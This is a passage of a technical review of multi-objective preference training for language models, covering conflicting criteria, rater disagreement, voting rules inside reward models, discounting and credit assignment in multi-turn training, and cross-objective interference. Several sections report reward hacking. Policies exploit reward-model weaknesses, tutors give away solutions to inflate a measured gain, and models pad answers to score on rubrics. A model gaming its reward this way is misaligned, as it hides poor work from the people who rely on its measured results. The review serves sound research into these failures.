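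| Second criterion | Dataset | Pairs in conflict with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 3% |
| Coherence | HelpSteer | 7% |
| Complexity | HelpSteer | 20% |
| Verbosity | HelpSteer | 23% |
| Brevity | HelpSteer | 77% |
| Instruction following | UltraFeedback | 16% |
| Honesty | UltraFeedback | 18% |
| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback | 19% |

For the human scores, these rates largely predicted which criteria training could improve together. The researchers used MODPO, a version of DPO that adds the second criterion through a reward model. MODPO improved helpfulness together with correctness or coherence at every weight they tried, but it never improved helpfulness and brevity together in the main setting. The prediction failed for the GPT-4 scores, where no weight improved both criteria. The trained models had begun to write long, repetitive answers, and blocking the repetition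 raised both scores, so the repetition caused much of that apparent trade-off.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict far more often. Li and colleagues count conflicts in 54% of the pairs in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), reward models for the two criteria ranked pairs of dialogue responses the same way only 26% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

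A nearly even split in preferences can still move a model steadily in one direction. Liu and Yan report that raters preferred the longer response in 57% of pairs in HelpSteer2, a later dataset. If all length differences were equal, most of these preferences would cancel, leaving a net 14% of pairs favouring longer answers. Liu and Yan predict such drift before training by comparing the total difference in length, or in another measured property, between the pairs that favour more of it and the pairs that favour less. The prediction was right on all six datasets they tested.

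Li and colleagues isolated the effect of conflict by training models on equally large datasets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs conflicted. Performance on both objectives fell as the share of conflicting pairs rose. At 90%, training one model per objective and averaging their parameters gave little improvement over the starting model. However, data with fewer conflicts gave developers a narrower range of trade-offs to choose from.

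Criteria that conflict on one pair of responses may still be compatible. A third response, such as a hint that is also as clear as the pasted loop, may be better than both on each criterion. Li and colleagues have the model write such responses, keep those that appear to beat both originals, and train on the new pairs. On BeaverTails this raised average reward-model scores by 2.1 for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness.

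Conflicting pairs can also be useful if each label keeps the name of its criterion. The method in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) chooses which pairs to label, and between 29% and 80% of the pairs it chose were conflicting, depending on the dataset. The paper compares this method with a version that excluded conflicting pairs and concludes that they help training. Dropping the criterion names is therefore part of the reason DPO makes poor use of a pair whose more helpful response is less honest.

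### Conflicts between raters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels behind two datasets. Raters disagreed about the better response on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which had four raters per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. These counts exclude cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 understates the disagreement because its developers removed the examples where raters disagreed most.

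The researchers then examined samples of these pairs by hand, allowing for several causes per disagreement. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in a response contributed to 14% and 24%. Much of the disagreement therefore reflects taste, which collecting more labels will not resolve.

Reward models trained on these data scored pairs that raters disagreed on about as decisively as pairs they agreed on, even when the models learned from every rater's label instead of only the majority's. Mixing opposite preferences may also lead reward models to rely on incidental features such as text format, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports. Stating in advance which preference applied helped to avoid this in that work.

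Written criteria may help raters agree. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), raters using explicit criteria reached an agreement score of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the raters were a small group of PhD students, and the researchers discarded 15% of samples for lack of consensus.

### Separate criteria and one overall score

A *rubric* seems like a natural replacement for an overall preference that comes without reasons. It is a checklist of criteria that a judge, usually another language model, marks separately. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that an overall verdict dilutes the individual criteria. If K criteria count equally, each contributes only 1/K of its own quality difference, and the label doesn't show which one decided the result. There is some evidence that the finer feedback helps. *RubricCraft* (2026) cites an earlier study in which checklists worked better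 than reward models for instruction following.

However, most rubric methods then add the marks together. As *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) acknowledges, the optimiser still receives one number, with no separate gradient for each criterion. The separate marks make the reward easier to inspect, but adding them lets high marks on easy criteria make up for a serious omission.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures this effect by training Qwen3-4B on medical questions. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness is the score on held-out criteria written by physicians.

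| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Each criterion scored separately, then summed | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Criteria grouped, with credit only if all in a group hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |

All three rewards use the same wording for the criteria. Training on the overall score gave better results than training on the sum on both measures, but it recovered less than half of the lost appropriateness. The model trained on the sum wrote almost 11,000 characters when told that a baby had a fever. It failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one against burying the referral in a long text. Length alone doesn't explain the lost appropriateness, since a version with answers 42% shorter scored only 27.1 on that measure.

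The result doesn't show that overall judgement is better in general, because the judge still read the full checklist and the comparison was between two ways of using a rubric. In science, one overall score recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while rewriting the criteria into groups recovered 7.5. In writing, appropriateness rose even with the plain sum. Separate criteria seem valuable for finding out what is wrong with a response, but adding up their scores brings back the problem that led Wang and colleagues to look for a sum that behaves like a logical "and".

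### The voting rule inside a reward model

Even when the criteria are clear, raters want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on the raters' pooled comparisons ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each response by its average win rate against the others. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the reward model can give any response any score.

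The proof rests on a simple property of the Bradley-Terry loss. Where it is lowest, without regularisation, every response a satisfies

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

Both sums run over the other responses c, and p(a, c) is the share of raters who prefer a to c. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the actual number. Predicted wins rise with the score r(a), so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score. With only two responses, the equation reduces to the DPO result above.

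Borda count ignores how much each choice matters to the person making it. Suppose 60% of the tutor's users mainly want working code and 40% mainly want to learn. The table gives invented values for each reply, and everyone picks the reply worth more to them.

| Reply | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected loop | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 60% |
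| Partial hint | 5 | 9 | 6.6 | 50% |
| Bare question | 4 | 10 | 6.4 | 40% |

The reward model ranks the loop first, although the loop has the lowest average value. The majority likes it only slightly better than the hint, while the minority finds it useless.

The ranking can also depend on which other options raters compare. If the minority liked the hint slightly better than the question, everyone would choose the hint over the question, which would raise the hint's average win rate to 70%. The hint would rank first, even though 60% of users would still prefer the loop. If the company then dropped the question from the comparisons, the loop would rank first again.

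No algorithm can always recover average value from pooled preference labels. In a counterexample by Siththaranjan and colleagues, response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one case, response B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. In the other, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Both cases produce an even split, so it is impossible to tell from the labels whether B is better or worse than A on average. Borda count agrees with average value when individual tastes vary independently and in the same way for every response. That condition fails when a particular response matters greatly to one group.

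The researchers also tested hidden context on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into harmful behaviour. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness labels 3.7%, and the one trained on both 25.1%. A different reward model estimated a range of scores for each response. Judging responses by the low end of that range reduced how often the harmful answer scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, without reducing the model's accuracy on helpfulness. The disagreement between raters could therefore be detected and used even though the data didn't record which question each rater had answered.

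### Raising the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studies how pooling affects a minority. The pooled loss is lowest when the reward model predicts the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by their share of the labels. Suppose 20% of raters belong to a group that prefers the hint 90% of the time, and the others prefer it 20% of the time. The pooled prediction is 34%, which is 14 percentage points off for the majority and 56 for the minority.

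Their impossibility theorem shows how this error affects the policy. It gives a lower bound on how much worse the pooled policy is for a group than a policy trained for that group alone. The bound grows as the group's share of the labels shrinks, as its preferences become more distinctive, and as the KL penalty gets weaker. Calling this an impossibility theorem overstates the result. When groups want incompatible replies, no single policy can match the best policy for each group, so the gap doesn't show that another single policy would be better for everyone.

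The proposed remedy has two stages:

1. Start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. Retrain each model on its own raters, then repeat until the groups settle.
2. At each step of policy training, find the group with the lowest average reward and update the policy to raise it.

The first stage needs a record of who gave each label, though not of which group they belong to. In tests with GPT-4 simulating the raters, it sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. The researchers also trained a single reward model on different mixtures of two groups:

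| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 2:1 the reward model was already no better than guessing for the minority, and at 10:1 it was wrong more often than right.

Judged by the minority's preferences, policies trained on the 10:1 mixtures beat the original Tulu2-7B model in only 45% to 46% of comparisons. The max-min policies won 56% to 60%, but they learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so it is fairer to compare them with the 1:1 policies, which won 52% to 54%. With only 50 test prompts, the difference between those two could be due to chance. The evidence that pooling unequal groups harms the minority is therefore stronger than the evidence that max-min training helps.

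The second stage also has to compare rewards between groups, so the arbitrary offset in Bradley-Terry scores can change which group counts as worst off.

### Choosing a rule

A company releasing one tutor has to combine preferences somehow. Whatever the training method, the tutor will give each reply with some probability, and some users would have wanted a different one. But this doesn't justify choosing Borda count in particular. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that researchers in social choice, the study of collective decisions, treat the method of combining preferences as a value judgement and not a neutral technical step.

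Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare rules by their worst case. They divide the best achievable average value by the average value a method delivers, and call the largest possible ratio its *distortion*. Each user values responses between 0 and 1 and prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(k · (u(y₁) − u(y₂))), where u is the user's value and k measures how reliably people choose what they value more. If each user gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

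(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k))

At k = 5, this is about 2.5, so in the worst case any method delivers only about 39% of the achievable value.

*Nash learning from human feedback* comes close to this minimum distortion when k is large. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time on average against those of any other policy allowed by the same KL limit. Reward-model training and DPO have at least about twice the minimum distortion even without a KL limit, and with one, their distortion can grow exponentially in k. These bounds are for the least favourable population, so they don't show that Nash learning would satisfy typical users better.

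The max-min rule protects people who lose out under averaging, but it can let a small group with unusual tastes determine the policy. Maximising average value accounts for strong needs, but the company would have to ask raters how much each choice matters, and they could exaggerate. Raters can also gain influence under Borda count by misreporting their preferences.

Some disagreements don't need a voting rule. About a fifth of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues examined involved prompts that left the task unclear, and in those cases the tutor could ask the student what she wants. Current evaluations can discourage such questions, because language models used as judges tend to pick a clear winner even where people disagree, and they penalise models that ask for clarification.

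## What changes when rewards come from whole conversations

A judge that sees only one reply often rates a question to the student below an answer, because the question's benefit comes later. A reward for the whole conversation can capture that benefit, but the developer has to decide how much weight to give later benefits relative to immediate ones. The training algorithm also has to identify which turns produced the benefit.

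### How a discount decides between an answer and a hint

Suppose the programming tutor can reveal the corrected loop, which earns a reward of 1 immediately, or give a hint, which earns 0.4 now and 1 eight turns later, when the student writes a similar loop herself. Reinforcement learning algorithms often multiply a reward that arrives t turns later by γᵗ, where γ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the hint is worth 0.4 + 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.83, less than revealing the answer. Without discounting, it is worth 1.4, which is more. Discounting therefore changes how the objectives trade off, even though their weights stay the same.

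A larger weight on the later reward could compensate, but the weight needed depends on the delay:

| Delay of the later reward | Value of the hint at γ = 0.9 | Weight on the later reward above which the hint wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 turns | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| 8 turns | 0.83 | 1.39 |
| 16 turns | 0.59 | 3.24 |

Being able to write a loop is worth about the same to the student whether she learns it in eight turns or sixteen. But a weight of 1.5 favours giving a hint in the eight-turn lesson and giving the answer in the sixteen-turn one.

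Scoring each reply on its own amounts to a discount factor of 0. The thumbs-up signal in the GPT-4o update came close to this. At the other extreme, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues give each tutoring conversation a single undiscounted score. Developers who still want short lessons can penalise length directly, as *PEARL* (2026) does when training a tutor that teaches by asking questions.

### Objectives with different discounts

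The company might want to discount future rewards steeply for fixing the program, because the student has a deadline, and mildly for learning. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves that a reward depending only on the current state and action cannot in general combine objectives with different discount rates consistently.

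In his example, a person chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

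The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same numbers, so playing one more day looks best again. Repeating this choice leads to the worst plan in the table.

The theorem assumes that the combined preferences meet the conditions for maximising an average, like the first four that Bowling and colleagues list. They must also be indifferent between two plans whenever every objective is. These assumptions force the combined value to be a weighted sum with fixed weights. Writing V′ for the value from the next step on, one step of that sum is

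w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂) + w₁γ₁V₁′ + w₂γ₂V₂′

Pitis also requires that a plan preferred today still be preferred tomorrow. With a single reward and a single discount γ, the last two terms would then have to equal γ(w₁V₁′ + w₂V₂′) for every possible plan, which is true only if γ₁ = γ₂ = γ.

The equation also gives the solution, which is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after each step, so that w₁ becomes w₁γ₁ and w₂ becomes w₂γ₂. In the example, the weight on work relative to play then grows by a factor of 1.8 each day. After one day of play, starting work is worth 2.70 and another day of play is worth 2.68, so the person keeps to the plan. An algorithm needs to store only one extra number per objective to do this.

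The theorem rules out adding objectives turn by turn with fixed weights and a shared discount. Language model developers can still combine objectives into one score, because a reward for a whole conversation can depend on everything in it. They can discount each objective at its own rate and then add the results.

A drawback of shifting the weights is that the priorities at the start govern everything that follows. If a student discovers halfway through the lesson that she needs working code immediately, that need would be heavily discounted. Pitis suggests letting the influence of earlier priorities fade, with some loss of consistency. In an example where preferences change over ten steps, one such rule achieved 3.163 of the 3.200 available under the initial preferences.

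### Which turn earned the reward?

GRPO gives every turn in a conversation equal credit, which makes the useful turns harder to identify. Suppose eight tutor turns contribute equally and independently to a conversation's score. Each contribution then has a correlation of 1/√8 ≈ 0.35 with the total, because the other seven act as noise. This noise averages out over enough conversations, so equal credit mainly slows learning and has little effect on which policy is best. If two objectives stop conflicting when each turn gets its own credit under the same rewards, the task did not force the conflict.

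In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer trivia questions in two turns, a Wikipedia search followed by an answer. In the search turn, the model could earn a reward of up to 0.2 for a working search and 0.5 for results that contained the answer. In the final turn, it could earn 0.2 for correct formatting and 1 for an exact match.

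| Training | Reward for search results (maximum 0.5) | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 4.7% |
| Final reward only | 0 | 0% |
| All rewards in one total | 0.37 | 33.5% |
| Separate credit for each turn | 0.39 | 50.1% |

The last two methods use the same rewards, and separate credit improved both searching and answering, so the two objectives had no real trade-off. However, the method with separate credit also normalises the search and answer rewards separately, as GDPO does, which may explain part of the gain.

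The method also takes a lot of computation, because it branches the conversation at each turn to compare alternatives. With eight samples per turn and eight turns, one prompt would need 8⁷, or about 2.1 million, conversations. For longer searches, Wei and colleagues therefore used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in which a second model, the critic, predicts future reward from each point in the text. Adding turn rewards from a language model judge raised average exact matches on seven question sets from 43.2% to 44.7%. This gain is much smaller than the one in the two-turn test, perhaps because a critic already assigns different credit to different turns.

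Rewarding individual turns can also conflict with the goal of the whole conversation. When Wei and colleagues split conversations into separate training examples, using each turn's own reward gave 29.3% exact matches, compared with 33.5% using the final reward. Training on turn rewards often produced high intermediate rewards but poor final answers. *UCO* (2025) warns of a similar problem in tutoring, where a tutor earns a reward whenever the student writes a correct step, whether or not the student understands it.

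Several newer methods combine immediate and later effects without branching at every turn. *MICA* (2026), on emotional support, normalises a reply's immediate reward and the total reward that follows it, then adds the two. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) rewards a question for the information it brings immediately and for how well the conversations that continue from it turn out. It caps the immediate reward so that one very productive question doesn't dominate the comparison.

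Dividing credit more finely among the turns of a conversation doesn't always help. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to help simulated users with tasks such as booking travel. They varied how they scored whole conversations and how they divided credit among turns. The table shows average scores across eight kinds of task.

| Conversation score | Credit for each turn | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
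|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of turn rewards | Equal | 0.466 | 0.508 |
| Discounted sum | Equal | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Discounted sum | By discounted future reward | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Discounted sum | By the turn's own reward, rescaled | 0.515 | 0.534 |

Discounting the total helped, while both rules for dividing credit made the average worse. In these tasks the turn rewards mostly measure progress toward one goal, so favouring early progress doesn't sacrifice a slower objective the way it does in the tutor example. The rules for dividing credit were also crude. The rescaling rule, for instance, gives every turn without a reward the same credit, even if one asks a useful clarifying question and another asks an irrelevant one.

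### Selling without repeating yourself

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, trained a sales agent with rewards on two timescales. They rewarded each turn for suitable length and penalised it for repetition or copying from a script. They rewarded the whole conversation for a sale and for following rules against false promises. Their method, DuCA, gives each timescale its own critic and normalises the two advantages separately before adding them.

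| Training | Sales | Compliance score | Repetition between turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 22.9% | 65.4 | 15.3% |
| GDPO | 22.5% | 68.5 | 17.2% |
| DuCA | 24.4% | 66.7 | 2.7% |
| DuCA with rewards summed first | 24.1% | 64.1 | 1.7% |

DuCA beats GRPO on all three measures, so the task did not require the compromise that GRPO reached. A trade-off remains between DuCA and GDPO, since DuCA makes more sales but complies less well. Separate normalisation explains little of DuCA's lead in sales, because the version that summed the rewards kept most of that lead. That version also repeated itself even less. DuCA allows a different discount factor for each timescale, but Yang and colleagues give the factor for turn rewards as 0.99 in the main text and 1.0 in the appendix, so we can't tell from the results whether different discounts helped.

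### Looking ahead before rewarding a reply

Training on longer conversations doesn't help much if the reward model still scores each reply separately. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and its reward was the average of the reward model's scores for those replies. The policy exploited the same weaknesses in the reward model as in single-turn training.

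*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards a reply based on how the conversation goes afterward. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average score of these simulated continuations. The score combines task success, a length penalty, and a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was. For example, if a user asks for code to split a text file into words, a clarifying question earns nothing for correct code on its own, but it earns a high reward once the simulation includes the better program it leads to.

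The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks. The table compares the original model, the same model with a prompt that encourages questions, and the version trained with online DPO, which builds preference pairs from new responses during training.

| Measure | Original | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document similarity to the target (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
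| Correct maths answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Tokens per maths conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

Interactivity also rose on all three tasks. On document writing, a reward with the same three parts but no look-ahead did worse than rewards with one, two or three turns of look-ahead. Much of the apparent conflict between asking questions and finishing the task therefore came from judging replies too early.

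Some of the conflict remained on a question-answering test outside the training tasks. The original model asked for clarification on 16% of ambiguous questions and 10% of clear ones, while the trained model did so on 53% and 28%. The trained model was better at telling the two apart, since the gap grew from about 7 points to 25, but it also asked many more unnecessary questions. A model that can't reliably recognise ambiguity faces a trade-off between asking for clarification when it's needed and not asking when it isn't, however credit is assigned.

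Wu and colleagues also had 201 people each write a document over at least eight turns with one of the three versions of the model. Those who used the trained version took 10.4% less time than those who used the original, and 63.8% found it highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the original. Some complained that the trained version asked them to repeat information.

### Teaching and telling

In the maths tutoring experiment of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, the penalty λ applies if any judge rejects the teaching. More of its settings show how the trade-off changes:

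| Training | Gain in student success (points) | Lessons that give away the solution | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Teaching reward only | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |

A reward model not used in training produced the teaching scores. The first step, to λ = 0.5, removed most of the leaks and lowered student success by about five points. After that, each leak avoided came with a larger drop in student success.

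But the student took the test on the same problem, with the tutor's words still in view, so a leaked solution counted as learning. Macina and colleagues tested the 2025 tutor on their own exam, in which the student can't see those words. Students' gain on the original problem was 0.22 with this tutor, up from 0.18 with the model it started from, while their gain on a new variant was 0.13, down from 0.14.

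When Macina and colleagues trained tutors on this exam, giving away the solution no longer raised the reward. Their full method also applies a fixed penalty to any lesson that contains a false statement or gives away the solution. With this penalty, a 4-billion-parameter tutor produced a gain of 0.25 and gave away the solution in 31% of lessons, compared with 0.23 and 61% without it. Withholding the solution therefore didn't measurably reduce the gain, although each version was trained only once. The better test removed the conflict that λ had been used to manage. Better credit assignment played no part, since both studies score the whole lesson once.

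Nothing that happens after the test can affect the reward, which creates another conflict. The trained tutor asked students to justify their reasoning in 21.8% of its teaching moves, more than twice as often as before. But it stopped assigning independent work altogether, because the benefit of such work comes over several problems and each training lesson covers only one. To solve this, the reward would have to cover later lessons too, since dividing credit differently within one lesson can't capture that benefit.

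### How far simulated users can be trusted

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, and gave more positive feedback, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. In training, an objective such as handling a confused or annoyed customer may therefore appear not to conflict with other objectives.

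Testing with a simulated user can also underestimate how well a model does with people. Qian and colleagues tested their 4-billion-parameter model on a guessing game, where it scored 0.61 with GPT-4o as the user and 0.78 with people. GPT-4o mostly answered yes, no or maybe, while people treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints.

Realistic dialogue is weak evidence that a simulator is good enough for training. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) notes that judging conversations one at a time can miss differences in how often users behave in certain ways, and instead compares simulators with 1,000 real conversations. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real sales rates across 50 combinations of products and customer types, so their simulator can predict which sales are easy. But choosing between two training methods requires predicting which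 agent sells more, which the correlation doesn't test.

The simulated maths student has a related weakness. In the study by Macina and colleagues, tutors that gave away the solution in 83% to 93% of lessons still produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14 on the new variant, which means that much of the measured gain came from the student's own attempts. The researchers therefore base their claims about teaching quality on other benchmarks.

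Evidence from real students is scarcer. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey, describes a five-month trial in a high school that combined a language model tutor with reinforcement learning to choose practice problems. Students in this program did better on an unassisted final exam than those given a fixed sequence of problems. The trial tested the choice of problems, so it doesn't show whether training a tutor to give hints instead of answers helps students learn.

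## When raising the total lowers one of its parts

Training on a total score can make one objective worse as long as the total rises. In the translation experiment by Ichihara and colleagues, for example, GRPO raised readability while accuracy fell. This kind of decline is known as cross-objective interference. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) derive a condition for when a small training step will improve or worsen an objective. They also tested nine ways of combining objectives and found interference with nearly every method on some models but with almost none on others. The condition accounts for some of these declines but misses several of the largest.

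### The covariance law

Consider one small step that raises the average total score s, with a penalty for moving away from the current policy π. For each prompt, the new policy π⁺ maximises

E[s(x, y)] − (1/η) · KL(π⁺(y | x) ‖ π(y | x))

where η is the step size. This is the usual KL-regularised objective, with the current policy as the reference and 1/η in place of β, so its solution has the form already familiar from DPO:

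π⁺(y | x) = π(y | x) · exp(η · s(x, y)) / E[exp(η · s(x, y))]

The denominator is an average over the current policy's responses and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If η is small, exp(ηs) is close to 1 + ηs and the denominator is close to 1 + ηs̄, where s̄ is the average total for the prompt. Dividing one by the other gives

π⁺(y | x) ≈ π(y | x) · [1 + η · (s(x, y) − s̄)]

Responses with above-average totals become more likely, and the rest become less likely. To see what this does to objective m, multiply both sides by its reward rₘ and add up over all responses. The objective's average changes by

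η · E[rₘ · (s − s̄)] = η · Cov(rₘ, s)

with an error of order η². For a whole dataset, the change is η times the average of the prompts' covariances. If that average is positive, a small enough step improves the objective. If it is negative, the step makes the objective worse.

For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one term for each reward:

Cov(rₘ, s) = wₘ · Var(rₘ) + (the sum of wⱼ · Cov(rₘ, rⱼ) over the other rewards j)

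The first term is never negative, so an objective's own weight never lowers it. The objective declines only if its conflict with the other rewards outweighs that term. The total rises by about η · Var(s), so the objectives can't all decline at once.

### Two replies, then three

The programming tutor from the first section scored its two replies as follows, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 1:

| Reply | Correctness | Being liked | Later ability | Weighted total |
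|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted loop | 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Hint | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

If the tutor pastes the loop with probability p and otherwise gives the hint, the covariance between later ability and the total is

p · (1 − p) · (0.1 − 0.6) · (2.1 − 2.0)

At p = 0.5 this is −0.0125, the sum of +0.0625 from later ability's own variance and −0.075 from its conflict with being liked. A step with η = 1 therefore lowers average later ability by about 0.0125, and the exact formula gives the same figure. After 50 such steps, the tutor pastes the loop 99% of the time. Average later ability has dropped from 0.35 to 0.10, while the total has risen from 2.05 to 2.10.

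With only two replies and fixed weights, the sign of the covariance never changes, because p(1 − p) is always positive. A third reply makes a change of sign possible. Suppose the untrained tutor gives a useless reply 90% of the time, which scores 0 on everything, and gives the hint and the loop 5% of the time each. Applying the exact formula with η = 1 gives:

| Steps | Useless reply | Hint | Pasted loop | Average later ability |
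|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 2% | 42% | 56% | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0% | 12% | 88% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0.10 |

At the start of training, the main difference is between the useless reply and the other two, which both teach more and have higher totals, so the covariance is positive and later ability rises. Once the useless reply has nearly disappeared, the main difference is between the hint and the loop, so the covariance turns negative. The rewards and weights stay the same throughout. A developer who saw all three objectives improve at first would have no reason to expect later ability to decline.

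Lu and Jiang extend the law to GRPO, which ignores some tokens whose probability has already moved far from its value at sampling (*clipping*). Their extension uses the covariance with the clipped advantage instead of the total. It requires clipping to remove only a small part of the update. Its simple form also assumes that the model has a separate parameter for every possible response, but a real language model shares its parameters across all responses.

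### Nine methods and an early peak in accuracy

Lu and Jiang say that an objective suffers interference if it falls far enough from its peak and at least one other objective improves after that peak. The fall must exceed both 15% of the range the objective covered during training and its typical change between evaluations. They chose 15% because a model trained only on accuracy lost at most 11% of its range, while models trained on several objectives lost 23% to 45%. The definition does not require one change to have caused the other, so single-objective runs are an important comparison.

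The nine methods include weighted sums with equal or changing weights, a form of Tchebycheff scalarization, and a Lagrangian method that treats secondary objectives as minimum requirements. Others combine the objectives' separate losses or gradients. Lu and Jiang ran all nine on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. They also ran equal weights and their own method on four more datasets.

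The MATH-500 experiments use the same three pass-or-fail rewards as the study by Lu, Wang and colleagues, for accuracy, clarity and brevity. With GRPO, interference appeared in 20 of 30 runs, 19 of them on two Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. Largely the same models showed interference with REINFORCE. Under GRPO, accuracy fell from its peak with all ten methods (including the researchers' own) on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, but with only one on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, nine of the ten methods showed interference, and the other hardly changed the policy. The Lagrangian and Tchebycheff methods kept accuracy higher on both Qwen2.5 models, but the responses were longer and less clear.

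The next table compares separate and joint training of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base for 315 steps. The drop is peak accuracy minus final accuracy, in percentage points.

| Trained on | Final accuracy | Drop | Clarity | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0% | | 0.03 | 989 |
| Accuracy | 53.5% | 5.9 | 0.89 | 505 |
| Clarity | 13.4% | 34.9 | 0.95 | 1,020 |
| Brevity | 0.0% | 15.3 | 0.00 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 35.9% | 14.1 | 0.99 | 113 |

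Accuracy was almost 18 points lower after training on all three objectives than after training on accuracy alone. Brevity is more likely than clarity to be the main cause, since training on accuracy alone already brought clarity to 0.89. The brevity reward compares each response with the average length of the model's past responses, so the target gets shorter as the responses do, and a model trained only on brevity ended up writing responses of two tokens. The earlier experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that rewarding brevity only in correct answers could help.

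The jointly trained model is less accurate than the accuracy-only model, but its responses are less than a quarter as long. Neither model dominates the other, so these results don't show that the jointly trained model is a poor compromise. A small model may be unable to solve many competition problems in 113 tokens. Interference, as Lu and Jiang define it, can occur while a model moves along the Pareto front.

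Larger models had the same problem. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 or a set of algebra problems. The first figure is accuracy before training, except for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, where it is the model's early peak.

| Model | First | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 67% | 51% |
| Llama3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 50% | 38% |
| Ministral-8B, instruction-tuned | 74% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 23% | 19% |
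| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | 31% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, algebra | 49% | 95% |

The first four models ended with responses of about 100 tokens. Qwen3-8B-Base shortened its responses too, but only from about 1,900 tokens to 650. It may have had enough unnecessary text to cut that it could do this without losing reasoning it needed. If so, the result depends partly on how much unnecessary text each model started with, and longer training might eventually produce the same decline.

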